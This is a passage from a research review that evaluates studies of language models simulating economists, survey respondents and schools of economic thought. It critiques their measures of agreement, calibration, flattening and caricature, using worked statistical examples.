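| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

The two kinds of agreement together make up 57 percent of responses for the economists and 60 percent for the models. The models therefore agree with statements about as often as economists do, but less strongly. A minister who asked a simulated panel about rent control would learn which way economists lean, but not whether they think the matter is settled.

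The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" for a third of the statements, more often than the economists did. Grok 4.1 gave that answer for fewer than 1 percent and rejected about half.

### Why a real economist scores only 52 percent

On average, a real panelist gave the panel's most common answer 52.4 percent of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models gave it more often. That is useful for predicting the most common answer, but it is a defect in simulating an individual economist, because real economists disagree with that answer more often than these models do.

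Anyone scored against a panel's modal answer tends to score lower when the panel is divided, even if they are just as good at economics. Suppose 80 percent of economists agree with one statement, while on another 35 percent agree, 35 percent disagree and 30 percent are uncertain. An economist picked at random would match the modal answer 80 percent of the time on the first statement and 35 percent of the time on the second, whichever of the two tied answers is counted as modal.

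The design also can't test the spread of opinion on a statement. Gürdal and Torul ran every model at temperature zero, where a model gives its most probable reply instead of sampling among several. With one prompt and one reply, each model represents a single generic economist, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to the 30 percent who are uncertain in the second example. The response shares in the table above don't measure this spread either, because they describe answers across 885 different statements. A panel that was unanimous on every statement, but agreed with some and rejected others, could produce the same shares.

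Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that they tried only one prompt and that temperature zero may not represent ordinary use. They chose temperature zero so that others could reproduce the results, which is a fair reason.

### Contested questions

The models' match rates fell for polls published after 2019. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions rather than recent ones. They tested whether the match rates fell because the models' training data covered recent topics less. They measured each model's error as the number of steps between its answer and the economists' most common answer, and found that the average error across the 15 models rose by 0.007 steps a year. After they controlled for how widely the economists' answers were spread and how many economists were uncertain, the yearly rise shrank by about 74 percent and was indistinguishable from zero.

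That is probably right, but the regression supports it only weakly. The time trend was barely detectable to begin with (p < 0.1), and the year and the two measures of disagreement together explain only 9 percent of the variation in error. Any respondent would also lose some accuracy on more divisive questions. Pairs of real economists gave the same answer 46.5 percent of the time on the least divisive third of questions and 31.2 percent of the time on the most divisive third. Showing that models handle controversy badly would require comparing the fall in the models' match rate with the fall in the economists' own.

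The practical warning still holds despite this objection. When Gürdal and Torul sorted the statements into 26 topics, the average match rate fell below 40 percent on some of the most disputed ones, especially in finance and macroeconomics, while the models' stated confidence stayed high. Every model also did 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points worse on statements about what governments should do than on statements of fact. People who want policy advice tend to ask what governments should do about disputed topics.

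### A test for memory at the training cutoff

A model's training data may include polls from before its training cutoff, along with their results and news coverage. If the model's accuracy comes mainly from memorizing this material, its error should jump for polls published just after the cutoff. Gürdal and Torul looked for a jump in two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, because the archive contains several years of polls from after their cutoffs. For each model, they fitted one line to the errors on polls from the 18 months before the cutoff and another to those from the 18 months after it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

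Gemini's error jumped by 0.213 steps (p = 0.028), while Claude's fell by 0.053 steps, which is consistent with no change (p = 0.664). Gürdal and Torul take this as a sign that Gemini relied on memorized precedents, while Claude may have been able to apply what it knew to new questions. They add that failing to find a jump in Claude's error doesn't prove there was none.

I would not put much weight on the contrast. The archive has about 62 questions a year, so each line is based on fewer than a hundred questions. Testing two models doubles the chance of a false positive, and the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.025, which Gemini's result narrowly misses. The results also do not clearly show that the two models differ. The published p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.10 and 0.12, so the difference between the models is about 1.7 standard errors.

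A follow-up test makes Claude's result harder to interpret. Gürdal and Torul measured how closely each model's reasons resembled the wording of the question, on the theory that a model with nothing to remember would repeat the question. Claude's reasons became less similar to the question at its cutoff (p < 0.01). Gürdal and Torul count this in Claude's favor, but if the cutoff made no difference to Claude, its reasons shouldn't have changed there either.

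### Confidence

The models' average confidence was 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate and an average confidence of 8.4.

Gürdal and Torul also calculated expected calibration error, treating a confidence of 8 as an 80 percent chance of matching the modal answer. The models' errors ranged from 0.061 for GPT-5.2 to 0.391 for Grok 4.1. The economists' error was 0.218, so 13 of the 15 models appear better calibrated than the experts they were meant to imitate.

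This comparison is unfair to the economists, because they rated how sure they were of their own view rather than how likely their colleagues were to share it. Economists with moderate confidence chose the modal answer most often, and the most confident chose it less often. Gürdal and Torul suggest that people who hold a minority view tend to be sure of it. Such an economist counts as overconfident in this calculation even if she turns out to be right. A faithful simulation would reproduce this pattern of confidence and agreement, but the models' average did not.

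Someone using a simulated economist mainly wants to know whether answers with higher confidence ratings are more likely to match. On the most contested third of questions, each extra point of confidence was associated with a rise in the chance of matching of about 16 percentage points for Grok 4 and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rise was less than half a percentage point, so their ratings were of almost no use on the questions where a user would most want them.

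### Scoring the written reasons

Because the models avoided "strongly agree", Gürdal and Torul looked for hidden conviction in the reasons they gave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote five sample justifications for each statement, one for each possible answer. Gürdal and Torul then used embeddings to measure how similar each of the 15 models' actual reasons was to each sample. A formula converted the similarities into probabilities:

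probability of an answer = exp(similarity to its sample ÷ 0.01) ÷ sum over the five answers of exp(similarity ÷ 0.01)

Suppose a model's reason has a similarity of 0.66 to the sample for "agree", 0.65 to "strongly agree", 0.64 to "uncertain", 0.62 to "disagree" and 0.60 to "strongly disagree". The formula gives "agree" a probability of 66 percent, "strongly agree" 24 percent, "uncertain" 9 percent and the other two about 1 percent combined. Scoring the answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree" gives an average of 4.12, which replaces the model's vote. Because the formula divides by 0.01, a difference of only one hundredth in similarity makes one answer 2.7 times as probable as another.

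Scoring the reasons this way puts 22.3 percent of the probability on "strongly agree" and 13.9 percent on "strongly disagree", far more than in the votes. Gürdal and Torul think the models' views are stronger than their stated answers, and that the most plausible explanation is that post-training suppresses those views.

Noise in the scoring could also explain the result, since it would move probability from the middle to the ends of the scale whether or not a model had any hidden convictions. Across all statements, the five answers received 14, 21, 19, 24 and 22 percent, close to the 20 percent each that an uninformative measure would produce. The measure does contain some information, since its scores correlate with the economists' mean answers at between 0.30 and 0.57. But the plain votes correlated more strongly for every model, at between 0.51 and 0.78. Panelists often attach comments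 to their votes, so the researchers could have tested the method by scoring those comments and checking whether it recovered the votes. Gürdal and Torul list as a limitation that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the samples and was also one of the models tested.

### Freshwater votes and saltwater reasons

Gürdal and Torul compared each model's vote with each economist's vote on the same statement, and checked whether matches were more common for economists from certain institutions. They classed economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater, and those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched freshwater economists 3.8 percentage points more often than it matched economists outside both groups, and saltwater economists 1.9 points more often. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 1.8 points for freshwater economists and 1.9 for saltwater economists.

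The paper describes this as a freshwater bias, significant in 13 of the 15 models. That count compares freshwater economists with those outside both groups. The comparison with saltwater economists is weaker. The freshwater figure was higher in only 10 of the 15 models, and a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least 10 times about 15 percent of the time. The calculation also uses all 45,983 responses, apparently including the 18 percent with no opinion. No model ever gave that reply, so each of those responses counts as a mismatch, and a department whose members abstained less would look closer to every model.

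The models' reasons seemed to lean the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write justifications for all 885 statements as three economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. They converted these justifications into votes with the similarity method and measured the distance from the 15 models' reasons. The models were on average closest to the simulated Acemoglu (1.10), then Saez (1.12), then Cochrane (1.16). Those distances hardly differ, but the gap was wider on the 346 statements where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart. On those statements, 14 of the 15 models leaned towards the simulated Acemoglu.

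So the models' votes look slightly freshwater and their reasons saltwater. The paper's abstract contradicts its results section by placing the freshwater lean in the reasoning. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the models combine saltwater reasoning with freshwater conclusions. It is at least as likely that one of the two measurements is wrong. The measurement of reasons is more suspect, because nobody checked the three simulated economists against the real ones, even though Acemoglu's and Saez's actual votes were available from the American panel's polls. If the simulated Cochrane is a caricature of a free-market economist, most models will look closer to Acemoglu whatever their own leanings.

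The votes of eight of the 15 models correlated better with those of Harvard's Raj Chetty than with any other real panelist's. That doesn't fit a freshwater bias in the models' votes either, though any model that predicts the typical answer will correlate well with an economist who has typical opinions.

### Agreement among the models

On average, two of the 15 models gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for two real economists. On the most contested third of questions, two models agreed 61.0 percent of the time and two economists 31.2 percent. Models from different developers agreed 69.2 percent of the time, almost as often as models from the same developer (70.8 percent).

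Part of this gap arises because the models answer "agree" 60 percent of the time. Two models that answered at random with their usual frequencies would give the same answer to about 44 percent of statements, while two economists doing the same would match on about 28 percent. This accounts for roughly half of the 30-point gap. The rest is real similarity, which also appears in the correlations between votes, at 0.65 for pairs of models and 0.37 for pairs of economists. This similarity matters for anyone who hopes to assemble a varied panel by asking several companies' models. However, all the models were told to be a generic expert, whereas each economist answered as themselves.

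### What models weigh when they judge a policy

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which economic outcomes most affect a model's ratings of policies. The test was a conjoint experiment, in which a respondent rates many versions of a proposal that differ in several features at once, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects the rating. GPT-4o mini played a finance minister, a central bank governor or another official, and rated a proposed policy from 0 to 100. Staff forecasts in the prompt gave a higher or lower value for each of seven outcomes. Five policies and 128 combinations of forecasts made 640 versions, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times.

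The table shows how many points the rating changed when an outcome was at its higher value.

| Higher value of | All five policies | Interest-rate decision only |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 | −17.5 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 | −15.9 |
| Inequality | −14.3 | −14.0 |
| Risk of bank stress | −12.7 | −18.1 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −9.6 |
| Inflation | −7.1 | −12.9 |
| Growth | +2.9 | −0.5 |

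Four other models rated the fiscal stimulus. Unemployment had the largest effect on the ratings of all four, reaching 42 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chupilkin concludes that models lean left on economic policy.

However, the ranking depends on the sizes of the changes. Inflation went from about 2 percent to 5 and debt from below 60 percent of national income to 90, while growth changed by only one and a half percentage points. Environmental harm had no number. A larger difference in growth might have ranked growth higher. Chupilkin also didn't have economists or anyone else rate the same proposals, so the experiment can't show that the models give unemployment more weight than economists do.

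When prompted to act as a central bank governor deciding on interest rates, GPT-4o mini still gave less weight to 5 percent inflation than to environmental harm or inequality. Many central banks are legally required to keep prices stable but not to reduce inequality. The role shifted the weights in the right direction, but most of the default priorities remained, even though inflation counted for almost twice as much as it did on average. A user could run the same 640 versions with "you are a monetarist" in the prompt and see whether inflation then gets the most weight.

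### Simulated forecasters and economic shocks

Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, built 137 simulated experts with more background than a label provides. They collected the careers of 47 real participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and had a model invent 90 similar careers. Each simulated expert also received the results of web searches suited to its background and one real participant's earlier forecasts for prices and unemployment. Because the survey publishes forecasts anonymously, the researchers paired careers and forecasts at random.

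The simulated experts then answered questions from an earlier experiment with human experts and households about what would happen to inflation and unemployment over the next year if the oil price, government spending, interest rates or income taxes unexpectedly changed. Lin and colleagues sorted the simulated and human predictions into bins and calculated how similar the shares of predictions in each bin were. The similarity was around 0.8 in most comparisons, including those for simulated households, and never fell below 0.5. The simulated answers were more uniform than the human ones.

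A simulation can score 0.8 on similarity and still match real economists poorly. In the simulated panel from the previous section, 80 percent answered "agree", compared with only 35 percent of the real economists. That panel scored worse than one with equal percentages for every answer would have, yet it gets 0.78 and 0.80 on the two measures that Lin and colleagues use, correlation and cosine similarity. Both measures are high when the simulation's most common answer matches the economists', and they fall only slightly when the simulation overstates that answer's share.

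The more useful part of the study removes one component at a time from a version run on DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how many simulated experts gave the most common prediction.

| Prediction | Full version | Without web searches | Without earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer oil raises inflation | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Dearer oil raises unemployment | 82% | 82% | 99% |
| Higher interest rates lower inflation | 93% | 92% | 100% |
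| Higher interest rates raise unemployment | 89% | 86% | 100% |

Without real people's earlier forecasts, the 137 simulated experts almost unanimously gave the same textbook answers, despite their different careers. Removing the searches nearly eliminated references to economic models but had little effect on the predictions. Most of the disagreement among the simulated experts therefore came from opinions that real people had already given.

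Because the pairing was random, no simulated expert had a real counterpart whose answer could be compared with its own. Lin and colleagues could therefore compare only distributions of answers.

### Simulated finance chiefs

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) comes closest to checking simulated professionals one by one. It uses a quarterly survey of chief financial officers that Duke University runs with two regional Federal Reserve banks. For each of 6,075 responses from 2002 to 2025, GPT-5.4 played the executive who gave it, at the same company and on the same date, and rated that person's optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. The individual answers have never been public, so the model can't have learned them in training.

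If the executive had answered the survey before, the prompt included up to 12 of their recent ratings. These ratings accounted for most of the improvement in the model's answers. The second column gives the share of the variation in real answers that the model's answers explained.

| Earlier ratings in the prompt | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One to three | 33% |
| More than three | 49% |

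Executives who answer often may be more predictable, so Graham and colleagues also ran different prompts on the same 3,594 responses. A profile of the executive and company explained about 10 percent of the variation, and adding web searches didn't help. The earlier ratings alone explained 31 percent, and all the information together explained 38 percent.

The spread of opinion followed the same pattern. In a typical quarter, simulated ratings varied 26 percent as much as real ones for first-time respondents, and 90 percent as much when the prompt included earlier ratings. Iadisernia and Camassa's simulations, which used biographies, had also varied too little. Hansen and colleagues gave their simulated forecasters biographies but no past answers, and Graham and colleagues think the resulting distributions were visibly narrower than the human ones in most of the quarters shown.

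The model's forecasts added some information beyond each executive's previous rating, though not a great deal. Among executives who had answered in two consecutive quarters, a forecast that was 10 points higher went with a real rating about 3 points higher, after the researchers controlled for the previous rating, each company's average and each quarter's average. The model did worse at predicting the executives' forecasts of their own company's revenue growth, where it explained 7 percent of the variation.

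These results look much better than those for the digital twins of ordinary Americans, whose 500 earlier answers hardly improved accuracy, probably because the executives' earlier answers were to the same question. The Clark Center mostly asks its panelists about new statements, so a simulated panelist would have to infer, for example, a view on rent control from one on tariffs, and past answers would probably help less. Graham and colleagues also warn that the method depends on the survey it simulates. If the real executives stopped answering, the model would soon have no recent ratings to work from.

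### No test on a named school

None of these studies had a model answer as a monetarist or a Keynesian, and there seems to be no published study that conditions a model on a named school of economics and compares its answers with those of the school's real members. Horton and colleagues simulated socialists and libertarians, but these are political labels, and the study did not compare the simulated answers with those of actual socialists or libertarians.

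One prompt in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) comes close to describing schools of economic thought. It defines left-leaning economics by naming Joseph Stiglitz, Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and David Autor, and right-leaning economics by naming Milton Friedman, John Cochrane, Casey Mulligan and Edward Prescott, and it lists eight typical views for each side. The right-leaning views include a belief that markets are generally efficient and concern about government overreach. None of the sixteen views mentions money or inflation. Friedman thought bad monetary policy had caused the worst slumps, while Prescott explained most booms and slumps by changes in productivity, so the prompt would give a model no guidance on this disagreement.

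The survey of Italian economists mentioned earlier may already provide the data for a proper test, since it recorded which school respondents said they belonged to and their opinions on policy. A researcher could have a model predict the answers of each school and of Italian economists in general, then check which prediction was closer to what the school's members had said. For monetarists, the main difficulty would be finding enough of them to survey.

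## Flattening, misportrayal and caricature

There is no direct test on a school of economics, so the best evidence comes from studies of demographic groups and political parties. These studies repeatedly find three faults in the simulations. The table describes how each fault would look in a simulated group of monetarists and how to measure it.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
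| Flattening | Simulated monetarists differ less from one another than real ones do | Simulated standard deviation within the group ÷ real one (below 1) |
| Misportrayal | They give the answers that other people ascribe to monetarists | Distance from real members' answers − distance from outsiders' imitations (above 0) |
| Caricature | They differ from other economists more than real monetarists do | Simulated gap between the groups' average answers ÷ real gap (above 1) |

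A simulation can have one of these faults without the others. If every simulated monetarist gave the most common answer among real monetarists, the group would be flattened but not misportrayed.

### Why training might cause these faults

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that misportrayal and flattening both follow from how developers train language models. They trace misportrayal to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a blind person writing about immigration probably won't mention being blind. Text that does contain the words "a blind person" may well be by a sighted author. A model told to speak as a blind person therefore draws heavily on what sighted people have written about blind people.

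Wang and colleagues think flattening arises because training rewards models for predicting text, which favors the most likely answers over the full range of answers.

This second argument is weak as it stands. If 70 percent of monetarists' texts oppose low interest rates and 30 percent support them, a model gets the best score by assigning those probabilities to the two views, not by predicting opposition every time. In the World Values Survey test described earlier, a base model's answers were more varied than real people's until post-training narrowed them, so post-training is a more likely cause of flattening. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to models trained to predict online text. They also tested a model whose developers had removed moralizing replies from its post-training data. Its answers were too uniform as well, so moralizing replies can't be the only cause.

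### Sixteen identities, four models

The evidence for misportrayal and flattening is better than the theory. Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans to study 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models also gave 100 answers each. The questions covered what it is like to have the identity in America, political issues such as immigration, and tasks such as judging whether a message is offensive.

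The researchers compared the models' answers with those of members and outsiders in six ways. One used embeddings to find the member's answer and the outsider's answer most similar to each of the model's. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question. When asked what life is like, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, their answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The researchers found no consistent misportrayal of several other identities, and almost none in the judgment tasks.

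One example of misportrayal is GPT-4's answer about immigration when it was speaking as a person with impaired vision. The answer mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", as if poor eyesight were the main influence on such a person's politics.

Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal is worst for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do. For example, white Americans rarely mention that they are white, but other people do. If so, misportrayal will also vary between schools of economics, depending on who writes about them.

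Flattening was much more consistent. For nearly every group and model, the simulated answers varied less than those of the group's real members on nearly all of the four measures. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Simulated answers from non-binary people often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, whereas some real non-binary participants pointed out that not everyone uses the same pronouns.

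The errors can also be larger for some groups than for others. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues had five open models stand in for 193 people who rated 50 identity groups in a study of stereotypes. The models rated historically marginalized groups more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively.

### An early measure of caricature

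In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to detect caricature without human answers. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers on a range of topics as 15 personas, such as "a conservative" or "a woman". They first measured individuation, or how accurately a classifier can tell the persona's replies from those of an unspecified "person", and if it couldn't, they didn't count the persona as a caricature.

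They then measured exaggeration. For each persona and topic, they found the words typical of the persona when no topic is given and the words typical of the topic when no persona is given. These define an axis in the space of embeddings, and every reply has a position on it:

exaggeration = (persona on the topic − "person" on the topic) ÷ (persona with no topic − "person" on the topic)

A reply scores 0 if it reads like anyone's comment on the topic and 1 if it reads like the persona talking about itself.

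The classifier could identify every persona better than chance. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad topics, such as health or "finance and business", than for specific ones, so Cheng and colleagues recommend specific topics. A user simulating a monetarist could likewise ask about a particular interest-rate decision instead of "the economy".

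The method compares GPT-4 only with itself, so it can't distinguish an exaggerated portrayal of conservatives from an accurate portrayal of a group with distinctive views. It can also miss stereotypes. The simulated women scored low for exaggeration, although one of them praised her new vacuum cleaner when asked to comment without a specific topic.

### When politics explains too much

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated groups with real survey answers. They wanted to test a common worry that models wash out the differences between groups, and found the opposite. Four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the demographic profiles of real participants in the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers each trait explained:

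share explained (η²) = variance between the groups' average answers ÷ total variance

Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5 percent of the variation among real Americans and up to about 67 percent among simulated ones.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical simulated gap between American groups was 2.3 times the real one, and the model misidentified the most extreme group in half the comparisons. In the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but the simulated gap was 74 points. Such errors could mislead anyone who uses the simulation to compare groups.

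These are the most striking cases, but the median rise in the share of variation explained was only about 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt. That range leaves out one small model that mostly failed to give valid answers. Some of the rise could be due to chance, because the researchers simulated only about 100 respondents per question. If 100 people in seven political categories answered at random, politics would appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation.

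The prompt may also have contributed. It asked the model to predict one person's answer from the profile alone, and even a perfect predictor exaggerates group differences if it can give only its best guess. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans support a policy. The best guess is "support" for every Democrat and "oppose" for every Republican, so party explains all the variation in the guesses but only 1 percent of the variation in people's real answers. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated group differences when they gave probabilities for every answer. Larger models didn't do better, and Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

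### Two kinds of variance

Wang and colleagues seem to have found too little difference where Chen and colleagues found too much. The conflict is mostly verbal, because Wang and colleagues use "flatten" for differences within a group and Chen and colleagues use it for differences between groups. Both faults can occur at once, since the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance between the groups' averages

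In this invented example, equal numbers of Keynesians and monetarists respond to the statement that governments should spend more in a recession.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Keynesians | 12% | 38% | 32% | 14% | 4% |
| Real monetarists | 4% | 14% | 32% | 38% | 12% |
| Simulated Keynesians | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated monetarists | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

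Scoring the answers from 5 for "strongly agree" to 1 for "strongly disagree" gives the real Keynesians an average of 3.4 and the real monetarists 2.6. The standard deviation within each school is 1.0. Both averages are 0.4 away from the overall average of 3, so the share of the variance that school explains is:

0.4² ÷ (1.0² + 0.4²) = 0.16 ÷ 1.16 = 14%

The simulated averages are 4.2 and 1.8, and the standard deviation within each school is 0.4:

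1.2² ÷ (0.4² + 1.2²) = 1.44 ÷ 1.60 = 90%

Each simulated school has only 40 percent of the real spread, while the gap between the schools is three times too large. If a real Keynesian and a real monetarist are picked at random, the monetarist will favor spending more than the Keynesian does 18 percent of the time, but this never happens in the simulation. Yet the total variance is higher in the simulation (1.60) than in reality (1.16), so someone who checked only that figure would conclude that the simulated economists disagreed too much.

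The share of variance that school explains doesn't distinguish the two faults either. It would have been 50 percent if the simulated averages had been right and only the spread within each school had shrunk to 0.4, and 59 percent if the spread had been right and only the gap between the averages had tripled. Researchers therefore need to report the gap and the spread separately.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) does this for Democrats and Republicans. The table shows its results for a 14-question survey on topics such as climate policy and taxes. Each figure is a multiple of the value for real respondents.

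| | Gap between the parties | Standard deviation within a party | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

All three models had both faults, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable, had them most severely. It answered all 14 questions at once, while the others answered them one at a time, which may have made its personas more uniform.

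Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar pattern in Europe. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey, including their personal values, and asked 15 attitude questions. Profiles explained 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers, compared with 70 percent in the simulations by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 percent in those by GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini's answers varied less overall. As a share of the variation in real people's answers, the variation explained by profiles was 62 percent for Gemini and only 47 percent for GPT-5-mini. Gemini therefore exaggerated the differences between profiles more, even though its unadjusted percentage was lower.

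Suchecki and Florès think the models behave more like judges estimating what someone with a given profile would typically say than like survey respondents. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a profile (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers did (0.44), but they correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the individuals they were based on. The models also tended to rely on whichever detail of the profile was closest in meaning to the question. If a prompt described an economist as a "monetarist", that word would probably be the detail they relied on for a question about interest rates, whatever else the prompt said.

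### When the differences between groups shrink

Models don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. Chae and colleagues measured how far each country's distribution of answers was from the average across countries, in both simulated and real data, and divided the simulated distance by the real one. They call a result below 100 percent "flattening", although the measure doesn't cover variation within countries.

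Four open models answered questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the prompt gave only a country, the simulated differences between countries measured 184 to 501 percent of the real ones. When it gave a detailed persona from that country, they measured only 14 to 59 percent. The first range overstates the exaggeration because the measure rises faster than the differences themselves. Increasing every country's real deviation from the average by half raised the measure to between 231 and 254 percent.

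The detailed personas probably reduced the differences between countries because the researchers drew their traits from the same list for every country. A simulated Indian and a simulated German were equally likely to have any given belief or habit, and those details affected the answers more than the country did. Yet the detailed personas usually came closest to the real answers within each country.

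If a prompt contains little besides a school's label, the label may decide every answer. If it also contains a long biography unrelated to the school, the biography may outweigh the label. Bianchi and colleagues found that some models barely respond to political labels.

### From demographic groups to schools of thought

Whether these faults carry over to schools of economics depends on several premises, and some fit schools better than others.

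**Texts rarely identify their author's group.** This is less true of economists, who sign their papers and often have known views. But a monetarist's paper may never use the word "monetarist", while a textbook chapter on monetarism uses it repeatedly. A model prompted with only the label could therefore still draw mostly on the textbook.

**Outsiders write much of the text about the group.** The share varies by school. Austrian economists have published a great deal online about their own school, while the text about monetarism comes from monetarists, textbook authors and critics. The risk of misportrayal is greatest for neoliberals, because it is mostly opponents who use that label.

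**Outsiders get the group wrong.** A Keynesian can learn Friedman's views by reading him, whereas a sighted person has to imagine what blindness is like. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. It asked language models which direction supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect an economic effect to take. Experts who checked the models' classifications accepted 94 to 98 percent of them. However, the experts may have relied on the same textbook picture as the models, and these are two broad outlooks rather than schools. A textbook can also describe a doctrine correctly but misstate what its adherents believe, especially if they have changed their minds, as Friedman did about money-growth targets.

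**Training narrows the range of answers.** This could apply to experts as well as to demographic groups. The best evidence on experts comes from *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026), which simulated 277 professional philosophers from profiles that listed their specialties and education. On a typical question, the real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the simulated ones. But the real philosophers answered only 19 percent of the questions, and if they tended to skip those on which they had no firm view, they would look more divided than they are.

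**Simulations overstate how much group membership matters.** The data on philosophers also support this. The models gave specialists in the same field similar, stereotyped views, and some of these patterns were absent from both the 277 philosophers and a larger survey of 1,785. For schools of economics, the risk of exaggeration should depend on the question. Monetarism is partly defined by the belief that money is important, so school may really explain most of the variation in answers about money, which leaves little to exaggerate. The risk is far greater on rent control or school vouchers, where monetarists have no shared doctrine.

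Flattening is very likely in a simulated school, caricature is likely outside the school's core topics, and misportrayal is the hardest to predict. Wang and colleagues' design could be used to test for misportrayal directly. Monetarists and Keynesians would each answer a set of questions twice, once as themselves and once as the other school. Researchers could then check whether the simulated monetarists' answers are closer to those of real monetarists or to those of Keynesians answering as monetarists. If the aim is to simulate a school's written doctrine, only misportrayal matters.

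### Proposed remedies

Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of real Black men, probably because names appear next to what people write. The same was true for Black women, but names helped less for White people. Even the improved answers didn't fully match those of real group members. The closest equivalent for a school would be to name an author, such as Allan Meltzer, or to supply the author's texts. That might reduce misportrayal, but a single author can't represent the range of opinion in a school.

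Raising the temperature makes a model produce less likely words more often. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4, its replies became partly nonsensical. The replies contained as many unusual words as people's only at the higher setting, and even then they were less varied by the other three measures.

Even without the nonsense, randomness is a poor substitute for disagreement. In the invented example, replacing 29 percent of the simulated answers with random ones would restore the right spread within each school. But the gap between the schools would still be twice the real one, and simulated economists would often contradict themselves if asked again. Bang, Kim and Min observed this kind of instability when they tried to make the Qwen model's answers more varied by raising the temperature, inventing life stories or telling it that real people hold mixed views.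 When asked again, the simulated respondents moved to the other side of the scale in 15 to 18 percent of cases, compared with 8.1 percent for real people who answered the same questions ten days apart.

Their remedy gives each persona lasting differences from its party. One simulated Democrat might be somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate policy and noticeably more liberal on banks. Personas who follow politics less have more of these differences. The researchers then adjust the answers to match the real percentages within each party. With Qwen, these personas changed sides in 7.4 percent of cases, close to the human rate, but the benefits were less consistent with GPT-6.1 Sol. The adjustment guarantees the right spread within each party, but it requires a survey of that party's members, and no such survey seems to exist for monetarists.

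Using a mix of personas can also add variety. Wang and colleagues found that short random biographies, with details such as a pet or a favorite meal, produced a wider range of answers than demographic labels in three of the four models they tested. They didn't check whether this range matched that of real people. In *Mind the Gaps*, Dahiya (2026) trains 400 separate versions of a model, each on public text by similar people. For a simulation of small merchants, the median version scored 0.775 on the accuracy measure used for digital twins. Dahiya works for the company that built the system. Accuracy on single answers also doesn't show whether the simulated merchants vary as much as real ones.

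Further training on real people's answers doesn't always help. Shi and Haupt trained a small Llama model to prefer philosophers' actual positions to the opposite ones. The pattern of the model's answers across questions became more like the philosophers', but the variance of its answers on each question fell from 0.042 to 0.028, further below the philosophers' 0.062.

The largest improvement so far came from putting each person's earlier answers in the prompt, as Graham and colleagues did for chief financial officers. To do the same for monetarists, a researcher would probably need their real answers to similar questions.

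## Coherence of a simulated worldview

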